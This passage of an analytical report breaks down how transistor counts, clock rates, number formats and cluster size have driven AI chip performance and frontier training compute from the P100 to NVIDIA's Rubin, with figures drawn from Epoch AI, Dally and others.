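The formula for speed has held up well for Rubin, a chip five years newer than the data and already in the range where the model predicted progress would stop. With Rubin's 28,672 cores and 3 nm process, the formula predicts 9.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The actual speed is about 40% higher, at about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, based on two operations per core per cycle at roughly 2.3 GHz.

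The model's limits have held up less well. It used process size as a measure of transistor size because the two had shrunk together in the past. But transistor gates on a "3 nm" process sit about 48 nanometres apart, and Ho and colleagues report that the IRDS roadmap projects 38 nanometres in 2037. If process size did measure transistor size, transistors in the A2 generation on imec's roadmap, nominally 0.2 nm, would be smaller than an atom. A chipmaker can pass the model's 0.7 nm limit just by choosing a smaller number for a process name, and transistors could nearly stop shrinking long before the names reach that limit.

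NVIDIA has also moved away from the limit on cores. The P100 had about 4.3 million transistors per core and Rubin has 11.7 million, because NVIDIA put the extra transistors into matrix units, which the model's measure of speed leaves out. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledged that the model also excludes stacked chips.

The predicted dates range up to 2035, so it is too early to judge them. TSMC's plans for new processes through 2029, listed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, make a stop in the first two or three years of that range unlikely. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a look back at an earlier forecast, argues that published physical limits often greatly understate how small and tightly packed devices could become. Even if such devices are physically possible, however, factories may not yet be able to make them by the billion.

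### Which obstacles could stop growth?

Only the size of the transistor sets a firm limit on density. Once gates stop getting closer together, growth in transistor counts will have to come from more layers or more silicon.

The smaller exposure field of High-NA lithography, larger caches and rising wafer prices make processor silicon more expensive. But the processor die is only about 1% of an accelerator's price, so buyers could pay several times as much per transistor before NVIDIA changed what it builds. Shortages of packaging and HBM can delay a larger product by a year or two, but they ease as suppliers build factories.

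Heat is harder to solve by spending more, because it limits stacking, which roadmaps rely on once shrinking ends. Rubin already produces more than a watt per square millimetre of processor silicon. A second layer of equally busy processors on top would double the heat that has to leave through the same surface. Designers can avoid this by putting cache in one of the layers, since memory draws less power, or by spreading the dies over a larger package. Either way, the transistor count can keep rising, but a smaller share of the new transistors will be able to do arithmetic at full speed in the same space.

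## How much of the gain in chip performance comes from more transistors?

NVIDIA's Rubin does 16-bit arithmetic about 190 times as fast as the P100 did in 2016, with 22 times as many transistors. Most of the remaining gain came from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor, but that improvement had ended by 2022, and 16-bit speed has since grown about as fast as the transistor count. The larger gains NVIDIA advertises come mainly from shorter number formats.

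### Three factors

A chip's peak speed is the product of three quantities:

peak FLOP/s = transistors × clock rate × FLOP per transistor per cycle

The last term rises when designers give more of the chip to arithmetic, build units that multiply whole matrices at once, or use fewer bits per number. All figures in the table are for 16-bit numbers, so they reflect only the first two changes.

| Accelerator | Transistors (billion) | Peak 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | FLOP/s per transistor | Clock (GHz) | FLOP per cycle per million transistors |
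|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 15.3 | 21.2 | 1,400 | 1.48 | 0.9 |
| V100 (2017) | 21.1 | 125 | 5,900 | 1.53 | 3.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 54.2 | 312 | 5,800 | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 989 | 12,400 | 1.83 | 6.8 |
| B200 (2024) | 208 | 2,250 | 10,800 | about 1.85 | 5.8 |
| Rubin (2026) | 336 | 4,000 | 11,900 | about 2.3 | about 5.2 |

The P100 and V100 speeds come from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, and the A100 speed comes from slides for an ACM talk. The H100 figure is NVIDIA's rating. Lenovo Press gives the speed of the B200, a standard Blackwell accelerator, and NVIDIA gives Rubin's. The last two clock rates are estimates based on the peak speeds and the number of arithmetic units.

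From the P100 to Rubin, the split is:

189 ≈ 22 (transistors) × 1.5 (clock) × 5.6 (FLOP per transistor per cycle)

Measured in doublings, transistors account for 59% of the gain, clock speed for 8%, and arithmetic per transistor per clock cycle for 33%. These shares depend heavily on the starting chip, because the V100 alone raised arithmetic per transistor per cycle about fourfold. Measured from the V100, speed rose 32-fold, and transistors account for 80% of that gain. From the H100 to Rubin, speed rose 4.0-fold while the transistor count rose 4.2-fold, as a faster clock partly offset a slight drop in arithmetic per transistor per cycle.

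The B200 dips in the table partly because the version shown runs at 1,000 watts. Lockwood's reference notes on supercomputer hardware list 2,500 teraFLOP/s for a 1,200-watt version, or 12,000 FLOP/s per transistor, which is almost the same as Rubin.

### What matrix units changed

The V100 introduced matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. An ordinary GPU instruction multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The V100's new instruction multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to another matrix, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

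Larger instructions save energy because they do more arithmetic each time the chip fetches and decodes an instruction and collects its inputs. *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a transcript of a lecture by Dally, puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on an old 45 nm process, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules that a single multiply-and-add uses. The matrix instruction has the same overhead but does 110 picojoules of arithmetic, so the total energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1. A designer can then run far more arithmetic units at once within a fixed power limit.

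For the H100, NVIDIA doubled the work that each processor block's matrix units do per cycle, raised the clock speed by 30% and increased the number of working blocks from 108 to 132. Together, these changes made the chip 3.2 times as fast as the A100, with only 1.5 times as many transistors.

Even so, multipliers take up very little of the H100, which does about 270,000 16-bit multiplications per cycle. Ho and colleagues, whose estimate of CMOS efficiency limits appeared earlier, assumed 300 transistors for a 4-bit multiplier. If the number of transistors grows with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit multiplier needs about 5,000. The H100's 16-bit multipliers would then use about 1.3 billion transistors, less than 2% of the chip's total. Adders and units for other number formats raise the share that does arithmetic, but most of the chip stores data, moves it and controls the work.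 In principle there is room for many more multipliers, but it is difficult to supply them with data and power.

### Shorter numbers

A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter. A 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres on a 45 nm process, compared with 1,640 for a 16-bit one, according to Dally's slides.

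Chips up to Blackwell mostly doubled their speed each time the length of the numbers halved. Rubin gains more than that from 8-bit arithmetic:

| Peak speed | H100 | B200 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billion) | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| 16-bit (petaFLOP/s) | 0.99 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 8-bit (petaFLOP/s) | 1.98 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit (petaFLOP/s) | – | 9 | 13.5 | 35 |
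| 64-bit (teraFLOP/s) | 67 | 37 | 1.2 | 33 |

Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as the B200. Its 16-bit speed is 1.8 times as high, but its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are 3.9 times as high. NVIDIA says that Rubin's matrix units do twice as much work per cycle. Judging by the rated speeds, this is true for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic but not for 16-bit, where each block does about as much per cycle as Blackwell's did. SemiAnalysis compares Rubin with the 1,200-watt version of Blackwell and finds the same pattern, with 8-bit and 4-bit speeds about 3.5 times as high and 16-bit speed about 1.6 times as high.

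Blackwell Ultra is the clearest case of a performance gain without more transistors. It has 208 billion, the same as the B200, but NVIDIA rates it 50% faster in 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA also cut its speed in 64-bit arithmetic by a factor of about 30 and in 8-bit integer arithmetic by a factor of 24, both of which most AI models can do without.

Scientific computing has gained much less from the growth in transistor counts. Rubin has four times as many transistors as the H100, but its 64-bit speed is 33 teraFLOP/s, half the H100's. NVIDIA offers software that splits each 64-bit number into several shorter ones and multiplies them in the matrix units. Lockwood lists 200 teraFLOP/s for matrix multiplication done this way.

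Using the fastest format on each chip, performance rose 1,650-fold from the P100, with 16-bit arithmetic, to Rubin, with 4-bit arithmetic. Transistors still contribute a factor of 22, but that is only 42% of the doublings in performance.

Advertised speeds can be higher still because of sparsity. If two numbers in every group of four are zero, the matrix units can skip them and finish in about half the time. Rubin's advertised 50 petaFLOP/s includes sparsity, while the 35 in the table does not. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (Li, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that Rubin is 1.6 to 5 times as fast as its predecessor. Dividing Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s by the 10 that a 1,200-watt Blackwell reaches without sparsity gives a factor of five, but the factor is 3.5 when neither chip's figure includes sparsity.

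### AMD caught up later

AMD's chips did not level off after 2022:

| Accelerator | Transistors (billion) | Peak 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | FLOP/s per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI250X (2021) | 58.2 | 383 | 6,600 |
| MI300X (2023) | 153 | 1,307 | 8,500 |
| MI355X (2025) | 185 | 2,500 | 13,500 |
| MI455X (2026) | 320 | 5,000 | 15,600 |

The speed of AMD's chips rose 13-fold in five years, as the number of transistors rose 5.5-fold and FLOP/s per transistor rose 2.4-fold. The MI455X speed comes from AMD, and the other speeds are AMD's usual ratings.

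Part of that increase came from the clock, which rose from 1.7 to 2.4 GHz. The rest came from more FLOP per cycle per million transistors. The MI250X did 3.9, the same as NVIDIA's V100, and the MI455X does 6.5, slightly below the 6.8 of NVIDIA's H100. AMD also gave up 64-bit speed, which fell from 163 teraFLOP/s in the MI300X to 5 in the MI455X. Two companies with quite different designs have both reached five to seven FLOP per cycle per million transistors. That may be close to the limit for current designs in 16-bit arithmetic, but two companies are weak evidence of one.

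### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally gives transistors much less credit. His 2023 talk compares the K20X, a GPU from 2012 that did 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which does 4,000 trillion. He splits the thousandfold gain as follows:

1,000 = 16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity)

The comparison is between 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X and 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity on the H100. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended it to the B200's 4-bit arithmetic, giving a gain of about 5,000 times in 12 years. That includes factors of 32 from number formats, 3 from the manufacturing process and a further 2 from the second die.

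Dally's process factor does not measure transistor counts. According to the lecture transcript, he used performance per watt to decide how much credit the process deserved. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors, so the H100 has 11 times as many. Dividing up the same thousandfold gain by the identity gives a different answer:

1,000 ≈ 11 (transistors) × 2.5 (clock) × 36 (FLOP per transistor per cycle)

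Measured in doublings, transistors contribute 35% of the gain, compared with 13% for the process in Dally's version. The two figures measure different things. Dally's factor estimates how much faster an unchanged design would have become at the same power, and extra transistors add little to that because the chip can't power them all. But NVIDIA also needed room for the matrix units, the caches and the wiring that feeds them, and the H100's design would not have fit on a chip with 7 billion transistors.

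The factors are also approximate. In his 2024 slides, Dally puts the rise in energy efficiency at 1,250 times. His factors, excluding the second die, multiply to 2,400, so some of them probably overlap or describe more than efficiency. The Next Platform, a trade publication, divides the gain differently, attributing a factor of 4 to shorter numbers and 100 to architecture. Going from 32 bits to 8 shortens numbers by a factor of 4, while Dally's 16 reflects the energy of multiplication. Both accounts attribute a factor of 2.5 to the manufacturing process.

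### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) found that specialised chips often improve little beyond what better transistors provide. This is nearly the opposite of Dally's conclusion.

A model built from datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs estimates how much faster a chip should be based only on its process, die size or transistor count, clock rate and power limit. In this model, a large 5 nm chip could do 1,000 times the work of a small 45 nm one, but an 800-watt power cap reduces this to about 300 times.

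They then divided each chip's actual gain by this physical gain. The result, which they called the chip specialization return, measures how much better designers became at using the available resources.

- **Bitcoin mining.** Speed per unit of area rose 510 times across chips built only for mining. Better physical resources explain a factor of 307, which leaves a return of 1.7.
- **Video games.** Frame rates on GPUs rose four- to sixfold in six years, but the return was between 0.95 and 1.44 in the five tests they show, which cover three games.
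- **Neural networks on FPGAs.** Speed rose up to 24 times, and the return reached about 6. The best chips, however, owed their lead over the others to more hardware.

The big exception was a change in the type of chip. Bitcoin miners moved from CPUs to GPUs, then to FPGAs and finally to dedicated chips, and each move brought a large one-time gain. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected neural networks to follow the same course as designers ran out of new ideas. They argued that once transistors stopped improving, specialised chips would soon stop improving too, a limit they called the accelerator wall. SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, published a similar argument on its blog that designs that get faster by running more units in parallel depend on having more transistors.

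The forecast was wrong that 5 nm would be the last process, but 16-bit arithmetic has followed the pattern it described, in which matrix units brought a large gain and the gains then faded. From the H100 to Rubin, the product of transistor count and clock rate rose by a factor of 5.2, while 16-bit speed rose by a factor of only 4.0. Dividing the second factor by the first gives a return of 0.8.

Neural networks tolerate small errors, so NVIDIA and AMD have been able to improve their chips' performance by using shorter numbers. Designers of Bitcoin miners, one of Fuchs and Wentzlaff's examples, can't do this because a miner has to compute an exact function. The gains from shorter numbers will also run out, since the industry has already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. In his 2024 slides, Dally still projects another tenfold gain in hardware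 efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement combined.

### Speed and efficiency by year

In broader samples of chips, speed also grows at about the same rate as transistor counts when the number format stays the same. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on software for simulating matter around black holes, finds that GPU floating-point speed doubled every 2.0 years from 2006 to 2023, and attributes this to rising transistor counts. The performance of a single CPU core doubled about every eight years after 2008. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of AI hardware found that 16-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, or grew 36% a year. NVIDIA's transistor counts per package have grown at the same rate. The analysis also found that, compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, matrix units were about 10 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and 12 times as fast with 8-bit integers.

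Epoch AI put the growth in energy efficiency at about 40% a year. NVIDIA's newest chips have kept up this pace only in low-precision number formats. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin does no more operations per joule than the B200, which does about 2.2 trillion. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 does 2.8 trillion operations per joule, the B200 4.5 trillion, and Rubin 7.6 to 9.7 trillion, depending on how much power it actually draws.

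Liu and Wong say that energy-efficient performance has risen about threefold every two years for 15 years, and they expect that to continue. This measure multiplies energy efficiency by speed, so it triples when a chip becomes 73% faster and 73% more efficient. If speed and efficiency grew equally, each would rise by about 32% a year, a little below Epoch AI's rates.

Liu and Wong, both of TSMC, attribute the trend largely to semiconductor technology. Dally, who works for a chip designer, attributes only a threefold gain over 12 years to the manufacturing process. Liu and Wong include packaging, circuit design and system architecture among the future sources of improvement, so they and Dally disagree partly about what counts as technology.

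### Waiting for memory

Real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that each new token requires a pass over every weight in the model. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. The arithmetic units often spend most of their time waiting for the weights to arrive from this memory.

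A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. NVIDIA's product page lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, lower than the 22 in its architecture article.

- Reading the weights once takes 70 gigabytes ÷ 19.2 terabytes per second, or 3.6 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets at most about 270 tokens per second.
- Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 140 billion FLOP. At 17.5 petaFLOP/s, that is 8 microseconds of work.
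- The arithmetic units are busy for 8 microseconds out of 3,600, about 0.2% of the time.

Doubling the number of arithmetic units would make almost no difference to this user. Operators serve many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user. With about 450 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights.

In practice, memory fills up sooner. The model also stores a separate KV cache for each user, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. For a model laid out like Meta's Llama 3 70B, this cache takes about 160 kilobytes per token at 8 bits per value, or 1.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory can hold the weights and about 130 such conversations. Reading all of that takes 15 milliseconds for each round of tokens, and the arithmetic units are busy for less than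 a tenth of that time.

Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than peak speed. The P100 read its memory at about 0.72 terabytes per second, and Rubin's bandwidth is 27 times as high. That increase is close to the growth in transistor counts, but it comes from wider and faster HBM, not from the processor's transistors. Shorter numbers also help, because a 4-bit weight takes a quarter as long to read as a 16-bit one.

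Training makes better use of the arithmetic units, since thousands of tokens pass through the same weights together. Meta reported a utilisation of 38–43% for its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s. The rest of the time goes on communication between chips, memory access and operations that do not use the matrix units. Software can recover some of this time. Dally's 2023 slides show the same A100 hardware becoming up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests within two and a half years.

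*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates how much a newer process helps once these delays count. Its model divides a program's running time into arithmetic, waiting for memory bandwidth, and other delays. For a large language model moving from a 12 nm chip to a 3 nm one of the same size, arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast and the other delays shrink by a factor of about 2.6. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because it does not depend on the processor's process. The overall gain is:

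1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

The time spent on memory bandwidth, 26% of the original total, makes up three-quarters of the new running time. The article also compares the V100 and the A100 on six AI workloads. The A100 has about 2.5 times the transistors and peak 16-bit speed of the V100, but it ran the workloads only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast.

### AI models that redesign circuits

Designers can also get more arithmetic from each transistor by finding smaller circuits for the same job, and AI models have started to help. In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had worked on Jalapeño, its first chip for running trained models. OpenAI's engineers estimated that changes proposed by the models cut the circuit area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and of its matrix unit by 10%. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead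 of two.

OpenAI also reports that parts of AMD's flagship GPU improved by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area, compared with circuits that AMD had already heavily optimised. It says this is equivalent to about a year of normal progress in under five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design that it sent for manufacturing.

All of these figures come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in them. If the figures are right, making each matrix unit 10% smaller would allow 11% more units in the same space. That is similar to the 7–10% density gain that TSMC promises from A16. But the saving applies only to the redesigned circuits, and matrix arithmetic takes up a small part of a chip.

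OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors, asking them to increase the number of instructions per second. Newer models did better, and all five scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI acknowledges that this may be partly because the models could leave out features that the tests did not use. The tests also allowed designs up to 16 times as large as the original, so a high score did not require using transistors more efficiently.

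## Do transistor counts track the computing used to train frontier AI?

Growth in transistors per chip explains only about a fifth of the growth in the computing used to train frontier AI. Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in 2025, took about 1,600 times as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, but each chip used to train it had less than four times as many transistors. Most of the remaining growth came from using more chips and running them longer.

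### Is capability proportional to transistor count?

Liu and Wong wrote in 2024 that an AI system's capability is "directly proportional to the number of transistors integrated into that system". They were arguing for larger chip packages and gave no measurements of capability. Their main evidence is a list of AI milestones and the manufacturing process of the chips used for each, such as 40 nm for the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and 28 nm for the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The list shows that AI developers relied on better chips, but not how much capability each extra transistor added.

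The claim is hard to test because no scale of AI capability has a natural zero, so "twice as capable" has no fixed meaning. One of the broadest scales, the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. On this scale, capability therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. Each doubling adds about six points, regardless of the system's size, if the whole rise is attributed to compute. Better training methods account for some of the rise, however, and a different scale could give a different curve.

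A model trained with less compute can still perform better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at coding and search. Developers first pre-train a model on large amounts of text, then post-train it on particular skills, such as solving problems with checkable answers. Before late 2024, most models took about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. New post-training techniques then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, although this estimate comes from limited data.

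Training compute itself gives a cleaner test of what more transistors contribute, because it has a unit and a true zero.

### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Its estimate for AI models since 2010 is slightly lower, at 4.4 times a year. At fivefold a year, training compute doubles every five months, while transistors per NVIDIA package have doubled every 2.2 years. Over five years at these rates, training compute would grow about 3,100-fold and the transistor count less than fivefold.

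Evidence for this trend is limited after early 2025 because the leading companies no longer publish the details. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. If the trend had continued, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Estimating training compute

The most reliable method counts operations. Running a model takes two FLOP per weight for each token, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. Training therefore takes six FLOP per weight per token:

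training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 989 teraFLOP/s and 40% utilisation, that comes to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% more than the first method gives.

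When outsiders know neither the number of tokens nor the number of chips used for a closed model, Epoch AI estimates its compute from test scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. On models left out of the fit, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2, was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much computing they do while answering. Its 2025 list therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

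The estimates for Grok 4's training run are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI puts the run at 246 million H100-hours, though it says its estimates rely largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague". The chips would have had to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak to reach the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, well above the 38–43% that Meta reported. At 40%, the same hours give 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI may have done part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

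Errors of this size have little effect on the growth rate. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew by a factor of about 4.4 a year. If the true figure for Grok 4 were half the estimate, that factor would be 3.8, and if it were double, the factor would be 5.0.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. Epoch AI assumes that xAI trained Grok 4 on H100s at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports that Colossus also has H200s, which use the same processor die, and some newer Blackwell chips. Treating them all as H100s gives:

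1,600 ≈ 3.8 (transistors per chip) × 2.1 (FLOP/s per transistor) × 200 (chips, time and utilisation)

Transistors per chip account for 18% of the growth measured in doublings, FLOP/s per transistor for 10%, and the last factor for 72%. Liu and Wong give a higher figure for GPT-3 of 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP (5,000 petaFLOP/s for a full day). Using it would lower the last factor to about 150.

The factor of 200 is harder to break down. GPT-3 is commonly assumed to have run on about 10,000 V100s at 20% utilisation, which would have taken 15 days, or 3.5 million chip-hours. Grok 4 used 246 million chip-hours, 70 times as many. Utilisation would then have to explain the remaining factor of 2.9, which is probably too much. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment on published training runs, finds that utilisation in large runs varied by less than a factor of two over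 six years.

Epoch AI did its own decomposition by fitting trends to the models with the most training compute since 2018. The shares below are fractions of the doublings.

| Source of growth | Epoch AI, per year | Share | GPT-3 to Grok 4, per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | × 1.41 | 27% | × 1.5 | 28% |
| Number of chips | × 1.69 | 40% | – | – |
| Length of the run | × 1.53 | 33% | – | – |
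| Chips, time and utilisation together | – | – | × 2.9 | 72% |
| Training compute | × 4.17 | – | × 4.4 | – |

Epoch AI's three factors multiply to only 3.6, because some models lack data on some factors. Epoch AI also left out utilisation, which rose about 10% a year in the 22 models with data. Even so, the two methods give very similar figures for the contribution of faster chips. Starting from 2017 instead of 2018, Epoch AI finds that chip speed grew 1.6-fold a year, probably because the earlier start includes more of the one-time gain from matrix units.

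Longer training runs cannot keep contributing a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that runs rarely exceed six months, since the hardware and software may become obsolete before the model is finished. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier training runs will reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 4.2 to 2.7 times a year, unless developers added chips faster.

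### Counting the transistors in a cluster

Liu and Wong's claim is more plausible if the "system" is the whole cluster that trains a model. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares a Google model trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384. A cluster's transistor count is the number of chips multiplied by the transistors in each.

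| Model | Chips | Transistors in the cluster | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer (2017) | 8 P100s | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 27 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10,000 V100s | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.5 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 29 billion |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 200,000 H100s | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 31 billion |

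Google trained the basic version of the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 12 hours on eight GPUs. Together, those GPUs had fewer transistors than one Blackwell package.

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the total number of transistors in the training cluster rose 76-fold. That accounts for 59% of the doublings in training compute, compared with 18% for transistors per chip. But the match was much weaker between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, when the cluster total rose 6-fold and training compute rose 120-fold. Meta's training run lasted about 11 weeks, compared with 15 days for GPT-3, and its chips did twice as much arithmetic per transistor and were used more fully. Between Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4, these factors changed less, and both the cluster total and training compute rose 12- to 13-fold. This near match could be a coincidence, since the transistor count for Grok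 4 assumes that xAI used all 200,000 chips in Colossus.

A large cluster also needs fast connections to make use of its transistors. Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture* reports that Huawei announced a design in September for linking up to a million chips and is testing a cluster of 256,000. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that a million chips could not work as one computer over the 200-gigabyte-per-second links between NVIDIA's racks. Xu has a commercial interest in this comparison, since Huawei's own links carry up to 800 gigabytes per second, but two clusters with the same number of transistors can differ a great deal in how much training they can do.

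### The world's stock of AI chips

Chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because installation takes time, perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running. H100-equivalents measure computing speed, but for recent NVIDIA chips they also roughly track transistor counts, because FLOP/s per transistor has changed little since 2022. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a B200 has about 91 billion per H100-equivalent. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold therefore had roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁸ transistors, if chips from Google and Amazon have a similar number per H100-equivalent. Rubin will weaken this relationship when analysts compare chips by 8-bit speed, because its 8-bit speed increased far more than its transistor count.

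These totals grow at quite different rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per NVIDIA package | × 1.36 | 2016–26 |
| AI computing capacity sold each quarter | × 2.5 | since 2024 |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | about × 3 | 2025 |
| Largest single data centre | × 3.3 | since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | about × 4 | 2023–25 |
| Frontier training compute | × 5 | since 2020 |

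Epoch AI, the source of the quarterly sales figure, found growth of about sixfold in 2023. It also found that the record computing capacity for a single data centre has doubled every seven months. The current record holder, Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ transistors if it uses Blackwell chips.

The world's stock of transistors therefore tracks training compute much better than the count per chip, and the capacity of a single leading company tracks it better still. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised their share of the stock by adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole, but their share can't keep rising this way for long. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies had 15–20% of operational capacity at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about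 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the stock.

### Money and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so compute per dollar has risen 1.4-fold a year. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for nearly 80% of the growth in compute.

Electricity data support a similar conclusion. OpenAI's data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Over those two years, its computing capacity rose about 17-fold and its power 9.5-fold. The growth in power accounts for about 80% of the doublings in computing capacity, and more computing per watt accounts for the rest.

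Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. The energy estimate starts with the H100 chip, which draws up to 700 watts. Servers and networking double that, and cooling and power conversion add another 20%, so each chip needs about 1.7 kilowatts of supply. The estimate also allows for average use below the peak. The cost estimate assumes about $2 per chip-hour.

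Spending on this infrastructure is still rising fast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45 billion more than their businesses brought in that quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36 billion left over.

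AI developers have made even larger commitments relative to their size. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, against $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Only about $70 billion is due within twelve months. This fits Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Paying for the later years will require much higher revenue than the $17 billion Anthropic earned in the third quarter.

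Chip production may be able to keep up with the growth in training compute. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 chipmakers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 20 to 400 million) for a single training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That run would use 1,800 times as much compute as training Grok 4 did, an increase close to the current trend.

### If the number of chips stops growing

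Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers' growth depends on the world's stock of computing, keeping up fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year. Investment would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of the current US economy. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

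The stock would keep growing even if spending levelled off, because each year's purchases add to it. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new. If companies kept adding 13 million a year, the stock would grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. Better chips for the same money would raise those rates, and retiring old ones would lower them.

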